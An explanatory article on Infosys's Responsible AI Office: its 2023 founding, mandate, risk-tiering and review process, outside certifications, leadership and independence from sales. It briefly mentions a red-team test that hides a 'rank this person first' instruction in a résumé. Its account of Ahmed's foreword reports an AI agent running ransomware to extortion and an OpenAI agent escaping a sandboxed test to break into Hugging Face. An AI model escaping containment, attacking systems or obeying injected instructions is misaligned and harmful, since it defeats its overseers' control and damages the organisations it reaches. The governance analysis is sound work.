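# The Infosys Responsible AI Office: its founding within Infosys Topaz and its development

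## Infosys Topaz and the creation of the office, 2023–2024

The Infosys Responsible AI Office is the central body for AI governance at Infosys, an IT services company with headquarters in Bengaluru, India, and more than 300,000 employees. The office writes the company's rules for AI, checks that projects follow them, and supports the AI products and advice that Infosys sells to other businesses under the Infosys Topaz brand. Infosys launched Topaz on 23 May 2023 and the office six months later, at a conference on its own campus. Infosys uses "responsible AI" to mean building and using AI so that it is fair, transparent, private, secure and accountable. Nearly all public information about the office comes from Infosys or from firms that work with it.

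### Why AI is a liability question for an IT services company

Infosys is an IT services company, which means it builds and runs technology for other organisations. A bank might hire such a company to write a payments system, test it, maintain it for ten years and take over some of the related paperwork. Infosys (2024) reported 317,240 employees in 56 countries at the end of March 2024 in its annual filing with the US securities regulator. About 60% of its revenue came from North America and 28% from Europe, and financial firms and insurers accounted for more than a quarter of the total. These clients hold sensitive data and work under strict rules, so Infosys has to handle that data and follow those rules when it works for them.

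Privacy is the most familiar of the resulting problems. Infosys often stores confidential client data, and many of its client agreements don't cap its liability for breaches of confidentiality. On 2 November 2023 ransomware encrypted systems at a subsidiary, Infosys McCamish Systems, and two class actions were later filed on behalf of people whose data was exposed. AI had no known role in that attack, but it adds new ways for data to leak. An employee may paste a customer's details into an outside model, or a model fine-tuned on one client's records may later be used for that client's competitor. Infosys lists the reuse of models among the risks in its AI contracts, along with confidentiality, data privacy and the ownership of intellectual property.

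Copyright is less settled. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, learns from large collections of existing material. The filing lists three open legal questions: who owns the output, whether training on other people's work is lawful, and what happens when a model has memorised some of that work. In most of its contracts, Infosys agrees to cover a client's costs if a third party claims infringement, and in some cases those costs could exceed what the client pays Infosys. For example, if a coding assistant reproduced protected code in a program Infosys delivered, the code's owner might sue the client, and Infosys might have to cover the client's costs.

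Bias poses a similar problem. In *The rise of the 'Responsible AI Office'*, Stevens cites an interview with Balakrishna D. R., who leads Infosys's AI business. He reports that the company processes about a million résumés a year and that AI assistants help its recruiters sift them. If an assistant favoured one group of applicants, Infosys would have to answer for it as an employer. If a client used a similar tool built by Infosys, the client would face the same complaint, and the two companies would also have to settle which of them was responsible. In its 2023–24 annual report, Infosys (2024) also lists explainability, reproducibility, model security and environmental impact among the issues it must handle in clients' generative AI projects, along with new regulation in each country.

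### The Topaz launch

Infosys started selling Topaz before it had said much about responsible AI. Infosys' *Launched today* (2023), the announcement of 23 May 2023, describes Topaz as an "AI-first" set of services, solutions and platforms using generative AI. Infosys said the offer included more than 12,000 AI use cases (specific applications of AI, such as sorting incoming insurance claims), more than 150 pre-trained models and more than 10 platforms. A pre-trained model has already learned from data, so a client can adapt it instead of building one from scratch.

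The release does not list the 12,000 use cases or explain how Infosys counted them. Later in 2023, Infosys applied the same number to "AI assets", a looser term that could cover a model, a template or a piece of code. The figure is probably best read as the size of the company's library, not the number of AI systems its clients were using.

Infosys also says in the release that a British bank had used Topaz to cut more than 2,000 customer service processes from a week to near real time. The release includes approving quotations from the French Tennis Federation and British Telecom. Since the brand was one day old, Topaz must have been, at least in part, a new name for work that Infosys was already doing.

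Beneath the release's headline, Infosys promised that a "responsible by design" approach "ensures uncompromising ethics, trust, privacy, security and compliance". "Responsible by design" is the company's phrase for building safeguards into a project from the start. The release does not use the phrase again or mention any office, committee or procedure for putting it into practice. The Indian newswire PTI repeated the promise almost verbatim that afternoon in *Infosys announces AI-first offering Topaz to accelerate business value for global enterprises* (2023).

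### The principles of 2023

Infosys (2023) gave some detail about the promise in *Responsible AI Vision and Purpose*, a brochure dated only by year, which sets out seven "pillars". The first four are openness about how AI systems reach their decisions, fair treatment without bias, wider access to the technology, and the protection of human rights. The fifth concerns jobs and has the slogan "Human + AI, not human vs AI". The last two call for innovation with a social purpose and for the spread of responsible AI around the world.

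Most of the text under these headings states aims. Infosys promises to make its systems "as transparent as technically possible", which leaves the company to judge what is possible. On fairness, it describes testing and auditing its algorithms for bias by race, gender, age and socio-economic status, but gives no results. It counts copyright and privacy as human rights and commits to building safeguards into its models. The inclusivity pillar covers affordability and consulting diverse groups during development, and the innovation pillar links AI work to the company's charitable programmes while keeping profit as a goal. Under the last pillar, Infosys aims to take a leading role in the global debate on AI regulation.

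Infosys is more candid in the jobs pillar than in the others. It concedes that some jobs "face the risk of redundancy", and its response is retraining, redesigned roles and an AI assistant for every job.

The second half of the brochure is more useful because it describes how AI projects are reviewed. When a team starts a project, preset workflows apply the company's guidelines automatically. A scoring system rates the risk of each use case. Low-risk ones go ahead without delay, software deals with the risks it finds, and only exceptional cases go to a human reviewer. Infosys says this removes the need for long manual reviews.

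The brochure also describes "responsible by design" in engineering terms. Automated tests for fairness, privacy, security and transparency plug into the tools the company's data scientists already use, and monitoring software then checks for drift, a change in a model's performance over time. The brochure also covers guardrails, which are programs that check an AI model's inputs and outputs and block or alter anything that breaks a rule. As an example, Balakrishna told Stevens that Infosys checks each request to a model for personal information and leaks of intellectual property, then screens the model's response too.

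If the system wrongly rated a dangerous use case as low-risk, the project could go live without any person having looked at it. The brochure gives neither the scoring rules nor an error rate, so readers can't check whether the risk scoring works.

The brochure closes with statements from four executives. Those from the chief technology officer and the general counsel share two nearly identical sentences, so a communications team presumably helped write them. The last statement is from Syed Ahmed, whose title is given as "Head of Infosys Responsible AI Office", so the office had a name and a head by the end of 2023.

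### From the summit to the stock exchange filing

The earliest exact date for the office is 29 November 2023, when Infosys held a Responsible AI Summit at its campus in Electronic City, Bengaluru. The published agenda (Infosys, 2023) includes the item "Infosys Responsible AI office launch and other announcements", assigned to Balakrishna and the chief technology officer, Rafee Tarafdar. The same page lists the seven pillars under the name "Infosys Responsible AI Framework", so the brochure and the office seem to have been parts of one launch.

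Managers from ANZ Banking Group, Société Générale and the Aditya Birla Group sat on a panel at the event about turning principles into practice, which Ahmed moderated. Microsoft India's general counsel joined a discussion of regulation that covered the cost of compliance and who owns a model after a client has had it adjusted. Nandan Nilekani, the company's co-founder and chairman, spoke on why businesses should adopt AI responsibly. The dignitaries also took a responsible AI pledge. The page is an agenda, so it lists the launch but not what the two executives said about the office's powers or staff.

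Publicity for the office was slow to follow. On 10 December, eleven days after the summit, *Business Standard* published an e-mail interview with Balakrishna, *Responsible by design cornerstone of AI-first strategy* (Baruah, 2023). Asked what Infosys had done to keep to ethical norms, Balakrishna mentioned technical and regulatory guardrails, frameworks that the company had extended to cover AI, and "dedicated offerings" for customers. The printed answer presents responsible AI as a set of tools and services and does not mention the office, though the newspaper printed edited excerpts and an editor may have cut a reference to it.

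Infosys (2024) told the wider market about the office on 27 February 2024, in a press release filed with the Indian and New York stock exchanges. Infosys used the release mainly to announce the Responsible AI Suite, a set of more than ten offerings for finding AI risks, protecting against them and advising on governance. It said the office "complemented" the suite and did not describe the office as new.

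This sequence probably explains why later accounts disagree about when the office began. When Infosys (2025) released a free toolkit on 26 February 2025, its announcement dated the launch of the office and of "dedicated offerings" to 2024. Trade publications repeated the sentence unchanged, including Scientific Computing World in *Infosys launches open source responsible AI toolkit*. The offerings do date from 2024, as does the company's certification under the international standard for AI management, which Infosys (2024) announced that May. Someone summarizing the year could easily have included the office by mistake. But the agenda and the brochure, both from 2023, name the office, so November 2023 is the better founding date and February 2024 is the date of its commercial debut.

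### The mandate of February 2024

The February release also contains the fullest early description of the office's purpose. Infosys calls the office "a centralized body for streamlining AI governance", where governance means the rules for who may approve an AI project and on what conditions. The company had practical reasons to centralize these rules. In its US filing, Infosys says that it has more than 90 group companies, that its size makes uniform policies hard to maintain, and that some of its internal controls have had gaps. Letting each unit write its own AI rules would have made the problem worse.

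The office also had to formulate AI risk strategy. The release gives no details, but such a strategy would ordinarily cover which risks the company accepts, which it reduces and which work it turns down. The office also had to maintain standards, policies and guidelines, the written rules that project teams apply. Like central governance, these two duties mainly concern Infosys itself. Infosys can sell clients advice on risk and policy, but it cannot set policy for them, since each client has its own board and appetite for risk.

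The office was also to ensure "adherence to responsible-by-design principles and standards throughout the AI development lifecycle", from the first plan for a system to its daily use. This made the office responsible for putting the slogan of May 2023 into practice. The duty applies to tools that Infosys builds for its own staff and seems to extend to systems it builds for clients, since the same sentence refers to the safe use of AI "across organizations". It would also need the most authority of the office's duties, because thousands of project teams would have to follow the standards. The release gives no information on whether the office could stop a project, whom it reported to or how many people it had.

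Other parts of the mandate concern clients. The office was to make sure that the suite's offerings kept pace with technical, policy and governance problems, and that solutions would "align with emerging guardrails for AI across geographies" ("guardrails" here means laws and official rules, not software). Infosys also gave the office a general brief for transparency, fairness, privacy, security and compliance, which covers both Infosys itself and its clients. In the 2023 brochure, Infosys had already quoted Ahmed on governance frameworks for responsible AI "internally and for our customers".

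The combination is awkward because the body that holds Infosys to its standards also lends its name to products that Infosys wants to sell. In one place, the release calls it the "Infosys Topaz RAI office", after the sales brand. Its checks can still be useful. A company that may have to pay for a client's copyright claim has good commercial reasons to check its own work, and the same people can reasonably do the legal research for both purposes.

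The office's legal research most impressed HFS Research, an analyst firm that advises companies on technology and outsourcing. Its report, *Infosys' Responsible AI cuts the fears holding the C-suite back*, is undated but probably appeared in early 2024, since it refers to a December 2023 court ruling and was written with part of 2024 still to come. The report describes a "newly-created" office with the task of monitoring regulation. In Europe, it lists the EU's AI Act, AI Liability Directive and an intellectual property directive, along with a planned British intellectual property bill and the British government's white paper on AI. In the United States, it lists the Copyright Act, the AI Bill of Rights and legislation that HFS expected in 40 states within six months. These items differ widely in legal force, from the Copyright Act, a long-standing law, to the AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding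 White House blueprint.

Infosys was also following court cases. HFS Research mentions the UK Supreme Court's decision that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent, and the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI. Both relate to the ownership and training-data problems in Infosys' risk disclosures. The monitoring seems to have continued, since Infosys' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the office as still scanning for AI risks and incidents two years later.

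HFS liked that Infosys would do "the donkey work" on legislation and spare the client's lawyers, though it advised clients to keep control of how they define fairness. HFS was not a detached observer, since its chief executive, Phil Fersht, praised the suite in the February 2024 release. The quotation Infosys printed, about responsible AI forcing many enterprises to slow their progress, closely matches a sentence in the HFS report. The report is decent evidence of how Infosys described the office in early 2024, but it contains no sign that HFS had tested the office's work.

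## How the office governs AI inside Infosys

Infosys gave its fullest account of the office's internal work on 29 December 2025, in its response to a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies describe in their own words how they manage the risks of AI. This Hiroshima report and a 2025 case study by IBM, which supplied some of the software, cover most of the steps an AI use case goes through from proposal to daily use. Neither gives the steps in strict order, so the sequence here is partly an inference.

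### From proposal to approval

Suppose Infosys' recruiters want a new tool that reads résumés and ranks job applicants. The team would presumably begin by registering it in the company's AI management system, the set of policies, roles, records and reviews through which Infosys controls its AI. According to IBM's *AI at scale*, the system covers tools that Infosys builds for itself, tools it builds for clients and tools from other firms. Neither Infosys nor IBM describes the registration step, though Infosys named a "Responsible AI Gateway" in its 2023 brochure as the software behind its preset workflows.

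The next step is to sort the use case by risk. Infosys has four levels:

| Risk level | How Infosys defines and treats it |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Poses an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and safety, so Infosys bans it |
| High | Significantly affects fundamental rights and safety, and must meet "stringent obligations" before deployment |
| Limited | Must meet basic transparency rules, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI system |
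| Minimal | Poses little or no risk to rights or safety, and faces the lightest requirements |

These levels closely follow the EU's AI Act. IBM says software does the sorting automatically, in line with the Act and the international standard for AI management, and fills in part of the compliance questionnaire in advance.

The applicant-ranking tool would almost certainly count as high-risk, because the AI Act puts software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates in that category. Infosys does not list the "stringent obligations" that would follow. The company's own rules may matter sooner than the law. The June issue of the office's monthly *Market Scan Report* (2026) noted that the European Parliament had voted to postpone the Act's duties for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027, subject to approval by the EU's member states.

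Every use case, whatever its level, must then go through an impact and risk assessment. Infosys says this always includes a data privacy check and a legal check on intellectual property, including copyright. Teams also need approval before using personal, sensitive or confidential data, and must document where the data came from and what rights they have to it. For the ranking tool, an assessor might ask whether past applicants agreed to let their résumés be used as training data, and whether any of those résumés came from a client's recruitment project. The assessor should also ask whether the tool should imitate past hiring decisions.

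The office seems to do much of the work of governing AI inside Infosys. The company says in *Corporate governance*, a 2026 web page, that the office conducts AI risk assessments, deploys controls and supports audits of "high-impact" use cases, though the passage mixes internal work with services for clients. *The Responsible AI Imperative* (Izard, 2024), a white paper that Infosys commissioned from the analyst firm PAC, describes responsible AI at the company as a central function that works with the legal, data, procurement and cybersecurity teams.

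A separate body, the AI Review Board, approves proposals. IBM says the board makes its decisions "early in the development lifecycle" but gives no further details. Neither company has said who sits on the board, whether the office has a vote, or how often the board turns a proposal down. It's therefore unclear whether the office can block the ranking tool or only prepares the file for others to judge.

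The board also has to make an early decision before most of the test results are available. It can judge whether Infosys should build a ranking tool at all, but it can't yet know whether the finished tool is fair. That question is left to the compliance checks that Infosys says take place before a system goes into production. Infosys lists these checks under "Responsible AI governance" but doesn't name the person or body that signs them off.

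IBM says that low-risk and pre-approved tools get "straight-through processing", which cuts down on manual work. Since Infosys also says that every use case needs an assessment, this route presumably automates the assessment instead of skipping it. For example, if a program that corrects grammar in internal announcements were already on Infosys' list of approved tools, the team would confirm a mostly completed questionnaire, the software would rate the risk as minimal, and the program could go into use without a meeting.

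A list of approved tools has a weakness, because risk depends on how people use the tools. If a recruiter pasted twenty résumés into the grammar checker and asked which applicant wrote best, the recruiter would be using an approved tool for high-risk work. Neither Infosys nor IBM explains how the system would detect that.

### Testing, monitoring and incidents

Before deploying AI systems, Infosys red-teams them, which means testers try to make them fail, using both automated and manual tests. Testers of the ranking tool might submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, or hide an instruction to "rank this person first" in white text on a white page. The team would log any problem in a risk register, decide how urgent it was, and change the design or send the matter to a governance review.

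Infosys uses both numerical and qualitative measures in its evaluations, and says the caveats attached to them vary with the project, its location and the law. It tests on isolated systems with tight access controls, though the details depend on the client and the project. This flexibility makes sense for a company that works in dozens of countries, but it means there is no public pass mark. An applicant therefore can't find out how large a gap between men's and women's rankings would stop the tool from going live.

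Once a system is running, Infosys keeps checking it for bias and drift. Infosys says on its governance page that it has set rules for retraining and revalidating a model when its performance slips. A ranking tool might drift if, for example, applicants began to list a new qualification missing from its training data. The guardrails that Balakrishna described to Stevens also run throughout this stage. IBM adds dashboards and alerts on model behaviour. None of these sources attributes the daily monitoring to the office, and the project teams probably do most of it.

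Infosys also limits who can use sensitive applications, discloses when AI has assisted a decision, and has a procedure for people to "contest AI-driven outcomes". The procedure would matter most to rejected applicants, but it would only help those who knew that software had ranked them, so it depends on Infosys disclosing its use of AI effectively. Infosys does not say how many people have used the procedure or whether it changed any decisions.

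Infosys assigns incident handling to the office more clearly than any other step. Infosys says the office keeps central records of all reported incidents and the responses to them. Staff then look for the root cause and track the case until they close it. If the ranking tool marked down people who had taken career breaks, for instance, staff might trace the fault to training data in which few successful applicants had taken one. The next team to build a hiring tool could then use the record to avoid the same mistake.

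Other groups also take part in the response. Infosys mentions an internal governance forum, an "AI War Room" and joint reviews by the legal, risk and security teams. It does not say which of them can order a team to switch off a system.

### The vulnerability loop

The office also looks for problems that no project has reported. In the Hiroshima report, Infosys says the office scans the market for new AI risks, vulnerabilities, incidents and kinds of misuse. It then works out which Infosys projects are exposed, identifies a fix, and sends the warning and the fix to the affected teams, usually by email.

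The public version of the scan gives an idea of what triggers this process. In June 2026, Infosys used it to warn that new Microsoft models inside GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were processing companies' confidential source code without their explicit consent. Infosys advised teams to check their settings and restrict which code the assistant could reach. If the office followed its own advice, it would have looked up which projects used Copilot, started with those that handled client code, and sent each team the settings to change.

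This is probably the most useful thing a central office can do for a company of this size. A single project team has neither the time nor the incentive to read about every new attack, and one researcher's work can protect hundreds of projects. But the second step depends on a complete register, because the office would not know to write to a team that had started using Copilot without registering it. Infosys has not published an estimate of unregistered AI use among its staff or figures on how quickly teams apply the fixes.

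### The system Infosys built with IBM

Infosys runs its AI management system partly on watsonx.governance, an IBM product that tracks AI models, their risks and their compliance with rules. The system also uses Infosys' own Topaz products and connects to other internal software. It separates use cases by the group responsible for them. In 2025 IBM reported that the system governed more than 2,700 AI use cases and had brought a "150% improvement in operational efficiency", with no downtime.

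The first figure helps to explain the automation, since one reviewer who spent a full working day on each of 2,700 use cases would need more than ten years. But "governed" could mean anything from an entry in the register to a full review, and IBM doesn't break the total down by risk level or say how many proposals the board rejected. The total also isn't comparable with the 12,000 use cases from the Topaz launch, which were probably those in the company's library.

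The efficiency figure is harder to use because IBM gives no baseline, dates or definition of efficiency. It could mean that each employee now completes two and a half times as many assessments as before, which is plausible for a company that had replaced forms and emails with a single system. It could equally refer to the speed of approvals. A faster process is an improvement only if it catches as many dangerous projects as the slow one did, and IBM does not report whether it does.

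The case study is marketing for watsonx.governance, which IBM sells. Infosys also has a commercial interest in it, because the two companies jointly offer the same arrangement to clients. In the small print, IBM describes its examples as "illustrative only" and warns that results will vary. The case study is good evidence that the system exists and of roughly how it works, but the 150% figure should carry very little weight.

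### What outside assessors have tested

The oldest outside check is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. TÜV India, part of the TÜV Nord Group, issued the certificate. Infosys (2024) announced it on 7 May 2024, less than five months after the standard came out. To certify an organisation, auditors examine whether it has the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that the standard requires, and whether it follows them. Infosys says external auditors return periodically.

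The certificate covers the management system, not any particular product. TÜV India could have approved Infosys' procedure for assessing bias without measuring how any hiring tool treats women. A manager at the certifier praised the company's "robust mechanism" for assessing AI projects, but the announcement does not specify which business units the auditors visited or what faults they found. Neither Infosys nor IBM has said whether the system already ran on IBM's software when TÜV India audited it.

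The other assessments come from CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration), a scheme for rating how well a company organises its engineering work. Infosys first reached Level 5, the top rating, in 1999 under a forerunner of the scheme. In 2026 the CMMI Institute, which belongs to the professional association ISACA, introduced an AI version called CMMI AI Maturity, or AIM. AIM groups good practice into eight domains: data, development, people, safety, security, services, suppliers and virtual working.

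On 11 June 2026, Infosys (2026) announced that it had completed a pilot assessment under AIM. The pilot covered the use of AI in developing, maintaining, testing and supporting software. The other participants were IBM Consulting and a smaller American firm, Government Technical Services Corporation, according to CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*. IBM Consulting had also sponsored the development of the model's AI content.

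CMMI Institute's *Infosys Drives Global AI Innovation, Quality and Governance with CMMI AIM* (2026) lists eight practice areas that Infosys selected for assessment, including governance, data management, security and risk. The same case study reports a Level 5 appraisal in 2026 that covered the development, security and data domains, but it does not make clear whether this was the pilot or a later exercise. The appraisal did not cover the safety domain, which deals with the likelihood and severity of harm from AI.

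The published results are mostly about productivity. CMMI Institute reports that Infosys beat its target for testing productivity by more than 22%, and that a healthcare client's support tickets took half as long to resolve. These results have little bearing on whether the company's AI treats people fairly or leaks their data.

Infosys also helped to write the test. Its chief delivery officer, Dinesh Rao, said the company had contributed to "the content and assessment method". The June Infosys scan credits the office with contributing "enterprise-scale perspectives" on governance and responsible deployment. The company's press release uses almost the same words about Infosys as a whole and does not mention the office. The Infosys executives quoted in the CMMI Institute's case study come from delivery and quality management, so those departments probably led the work.

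On 25 November 2026, Infosys (2026) announced that it was the first organisation in the world to reach Level 5 under AIM. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5* that the assessor was Benchmarked, a licensed partner of the CMMI Institute that had also worked on the pilot programme. Benchmarked sampled more than 1,000 projects across Infosys' service lines and regions. The review covered AI governance, risk management and productivity, but only within software engineering and service delivery. Lagonsin mentions the office as one of several supporting structures, alongside the company's AI centres of excellence.

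The size of the sample makes this the strongest outside evidence that Infosys applies its AI processes consistently. It matters less that Infosys was first, because the model had been on the market for only five months and few competitors could have completed an assessment. The review's scope would probably have excluded the applicant-ranking tool, since an internal hiring tool is neither software engineering nor a service to a client. No assessor has published the error rate for risk scoring, which the 2023 brochure left out.

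### What outsiders can see

Infosys was the first Indian organisation to report under the Hiroshima framework and among the first 25 worldwide, according to the June Infosys scan. Reporting was voluntary, and Infosys disclosed much about its procedures that it had not published before, but almost no results. The report gives no totals for incidents, rejected use cases or failed tests, and Infosys left blank every request for further comments and supporting documents in the first five sections.

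Infosys keeps technical documentation on internal portals and websites, where developers' access depends on their role. It updates the documents for its own use cases once a year, or sooner if the function, data or model changes significantly. For client projects, the contract determines who sees the results of risk evaluations, the privacy terms and the sources of training data. Infosys tells clients, regulators and internal bodies about incidents "as appropriate" and reports them publicly only when compliance rules or contracts require it.

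Infosys cites confidentiality, above all towards its clients. This is a serious reason, because a bank would not want its supplier to publish the weaknesses of its fraud detection system, and Infosys could face large claims if it did. But client confidentiality can't explain why Infosys says nothing about the tools it uses on its own staff and job applicants, because no client owns that information. It also wouldn't prevent Infosys from publishing totals, such as the number of high-risk use cases or of incidents closed in a year, since these would not identify anyone.

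## Who leads the office and where it sits in the company

Syed Ahmed has led the Responsible AI Office since its launch in November 2023 and still led it in July 2026. Infosys has published much about his opinions and his work on standards, but very little about whom he reports to.

### Syed Ahmed

At the 2023 summit, Ahmed's title was "Head of Infosys Responsible AI". Two undated profiles, OpenUK's *Syed Quiser Ahmed* (his full name) and Outlook Business' *Syed Ahmed*, list him as associate vice president ("AVP") and head of the office. In the July 2026 Market Scan Report, Infosys calls him "Global Head". The office also has regional heads, so "Global" probably distinguishes him from them rather than indicating a change in his job.

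Ahmed's rank of associate vice president is modest for someone whose rules apply to the whole company. In its annual report for 2025–26, Infosys (2026) lists its chief risk officer as an executive vice president, with at least two grades between that rank and Ahmed's. Ahmed may have been promoted since the profiles appeared.

*Syed Ahmed*, a profile from the British research programme RAi UK, describes his work within and beyond Infosys. He develops the technical, procedural and policy guardrails that keep the company's AI projects within legal, security and privacy standards. He also works with policymakers, universities and industry bodies outside the company. He belongs to SC 42, the international committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and to LITD 30, the Indian standards bureau's committee on AI. He is also "NIST Primary for AI Safety", which presumably makes him Infosys's main contact on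 AI safety at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In the foreword to the July 2026 scan, Ahmed draws on two incidents to argue that companies can't treat cybersecurity and responsible AI as separate subjects. Infosys labels the foreword as his own view. In the first incident, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own) ran a ransomware attack through to extortion after gaining initial access. In the second, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where it took about 17,600 actions.

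Ahmed mainly argues that a rulebook written before deployment can't cover everything agents might try, because they make decisions while they run and new agents can appear during a task. He still wants safeguards in the design but calls them "no longer sufficient". He proposes a control layer, independent of the agent, with "non-bypassable hooks" that govern important actions as they happen. If an agent tried to pay a supplier, for instance, this layer would check the payment against company policy before any money moved, and the agent couldn't switch the check off.

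This goes further than "responsible by design" and seems a sensible response to agents. But a sandbox is already a control outside the agent, and the OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. "Non-bypassable" is therefore an aim that is hard to meet. Someone would also have to decide which actions are important enough to check.

Ahmed also proposes a way to handle the growing number of AI laws. He thinks it unrealistic to expect every country to adopt the same one, so he suggests "AI Governance adapters", which would use shared terms and lists of controls to map one set of rules onto another. A company like Infosys could then avoid a lot of duplicated work, for example by running a bias test once and using the result as evidence under several laws. The adapters would help less where two laws require different things, because the company would still have to satisfy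 both. He would eventually like a jointly maintained database that links regulations, risks, tests and evidence across countries, though he concedes that no single company or regulator could build it.

### Balakrishna and the regional heads

Balakrishna D. R. is the senior executive most closely associated with the office in public. He was scheduled to launch it at the summit and has since explained the company's approach in interviews. His title in 2026 is "Head – Global Services". When Infosys (2026) presented its AI strategy to investors that February, his slides covered the use of AI agents in software development, maintenance, testing and back-office work. He therefore speaks for responsible AI and also sells the kind of work that the office has to check.

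Ashish Tewari heads the office in Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and India, and edits the Market Scan Report. OpenUK's profile, *Ashish Tewari*, gives his title as "Head of Infosys Responsible AI Office, India", so his region seems to have grown since OpenUK wrote it. If a conference programme or news story leaves out "India", he appears to hold Ahmed's job.

Tewari works on both internal control and products. He had a central part in the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and he and his team built the Responsible AI Toolkit, which Infosys later released to the public. He has also managed AI projects for large clients.

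Mandanna Appanderanda Nanaiah leads responsible AI in the Americas from Texas. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Mandanna Appanderanda Nanaiah*, he runs "evangelization & advisory services" for Infosys customers in the region and talks to them about AI strategy, governance and cloud computing. The profile doesn't mention any role in assessing the company's own projects.

Srinivasan Sivasubramanian, listed in the scan as "Srinivasan S", leads policy advocacy, consultancy and customer outreach rather than a region. OpenUK's *Srinivasan Sivasubramanian* also lists him as AI Ethics Officer. He helps clients set up their own responsible AI offices "from concept to completion" and is aligning Infosys's AI policy with UNESCO's recommendations on ethics. Like Ahmed, he sits on SC 42 and LITD 30.

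None of these profiles names a head for Europe, although the region brings in 32% of Infosys' revenue and has the most detailed AI law.

### The office's place in the company

The cover of the July scan credits the "Infosys Topaz Responsible AI Office", a name that places the office under the Topaz sales brand. Of the six contributors thanked at the back, four work for the office and two for Topaz branding and communications. The issue also includes a catalogue of client offerings.

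Infosys' *ESG Report 2025-26* (2026), the company's annual account of its environmental, social and governance work, places the office in the part on compliance and integrity, between regulatory compliance and the policy on anti-competitive practices. Infosys says there that an internal AI Policy governs its work on responsible AI.

The ESG report also covers the Data Privacy Office, an older unit with a similar job. Infosys describes that unit's position much more precisely:

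| | Data Privacy Office | Responsible AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Infosys calls it independent | Infosys calls it "dedicated" |
| Reporting line | Directly to top management | Not stated |
| Route to the board | Through three councils to the Risk Management Committee | Not stated |
| Place in the risk structure | Named among the second-line functions | Not named |

The last row refers to a common way of organising risk management into three lines. Business managers in the first line take risks and must control them. Specialist functions in the second line track and govern those risks, and internal audit in the third line checks whether the system works. In its annual report, Infosys names information security, data privacy, quality, delivery risk, business continuity, legal and compliance as second-line functions. The list ends with "etc.", so the office could belong there,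 but Infosys doesn't say so.

An AI problem can still reach the board. Infosys says its Risk Office monitored AI risks during the year, and key risks go to the board's Risk Management Committee every quarter. D. Sundaram, the lead independent director, chaired that committee in June 2025, according to Infosys' *The 44th Annual General Meeting* (2025). If an AI system leaked personal data, the Data Privacy Office could take it up through its own councils, but there is no such obvious route for a biased model that leaked nothing.

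In the risk section of its annual report, Infosys treats AI mainly as a threat to sales. It warns that it could lose contracts, market share and profit if it fails to adapt its services or expand new ones. Most of the remedies it lists are innovation, investment and training. It also promises to "identify and mitigate operational issues", but the entry on AI risk doesn't mention bias, unsafe agents or the Responsible AI Office.

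Board oversight of the AI Policy is also unclear. Infosys' *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report* (2026), a disclosure that Indian regulators require, lists the policies that support nine principles of responsible business. The list includes the code of conduct, the supplier code and the privacy statement, but no AI policy. A separate table showing which board committees oversee the main policies doesn't include AI either, but Infosys lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certification under the ninth principle, which concerns customers.

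The annual report's risk section, the ESG report's compliance pages and the Hiroshima report also omit the office's staff numbers and budget. In the Hiroshima report, Infosys says it channels research and investment in AI safety through the office but gives no amount. The profiles and the July scan name seven people who work on responsible AI, probably a small part of the total. Infosys (2026) said in February that it had more than 4,600 AI projects under way. With that many projects, a dozen assessors could do little more than run the software and look at the worst cases, while several hundred could work with project teams.

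None of the three documents gives the office the power to stop a project. The office may have that power under the internal AI Policy, or it may have to rely on the AI Review Board. Infosys does describe a similar power for its compliance function, which under the anti-bribery rules may approve or reject a request for a sensitive transaction, or recommend further safeguards.

### AI Trust and the next chief executive

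At an investor day in Bengaluru on 17 February 2026, Infosys presented six areas in which it expects AI to create new work. The first five were AI strategy and engineering, preparing data for AI, redesigning business processes, modernising old software, and AI in physical devices. The sixth was "AI Trust", which Infosys defines as making sure AI systems and agents follow "responsible, secure, and ethical AI practices" throughout their lifecycle.

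Infosys told investors to expect growth in AI Trust because agents that act by themselves carry risks and regulatory expectations are rising. The services it gave as examples were risk assessments, policy design and governance services. The office already does all of this work inside Infosys, so the company was presenting its control work as a source of revenue. The two chief delivery officers, Satish H. C. and Dinesh Rao, gave that part of the presentation, and Ahmed was not on the agenda.

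AI Trust could bring in large sums, though most of the money may come from the other areas. Infosys cited an industry estimate that the whole market for AI-first services would be worth $300–400 billion by 2030. In his letter to shareholders, the chief executive, Salil Parekh, wrote that the six areas together made up 5.5% of Infosys' revenue in the third quarter of the financial year. That share of the company's annual revenue of about $20 billion would be roughly $1.1 billion. Infosys didn't say how much of the revenue from the six areas came from AI Trust.

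On 23 July 2026, Infosys named Ashiss Kumar Dash to succeed Parekh as chief executive from 1 April 2027, subject to statutory requirements, according to IANS's *Infosys announces Ashiss Kumar Dash as CEO-Designate* (2026). Dash runs the business that serves energy, utilities, resources and services clients, as well as the company's sustainability business. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman, said the board wanted someone who could drive "bold transformation" while preserving the company's values and its customers' trust.

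The announcement, as IANS reported it, didn't mention responsible AI. Dash's career in client-facing work could make him more eager to sell AI Trust, or more aware of the damage a failure would do with a client he knows. A more useful sign will be whether he changes the office's reporting line.

### Independence from sales

Suppose an insurer wants Infosys to build an agent that rejects claims without human review, and is also considering paying Infosys for advice on AI governance. If the office's assessors conclude that the agent isn't safe and say so, Infosys may lose both contracts, and some of the assessors' colleagues may have spent months trying to win the second.

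There are still good reasons to keep the office close to the business, including Infosys's own liability. An assessor who joins while the team is choosing its data can suggest a human check on rejected claims, which is easier to add then than after launch. A remote compliance unit might see only the finished agent. People like Tewari, who have built tools and run projects, are also more likely to propose a fix that engineers will use.

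The office seems willing to say things a business partner might not like. In June 2026 it warned about GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, four months after Infosys told investors it was building a commerce platform for Microsoft. Microsoft doesn't seem to have taken offence, since two of its policy directors wrote the guest article in the July scan. Still, Infosys gives up far less by warning about a supplier's settings than it would by turning down a contract.

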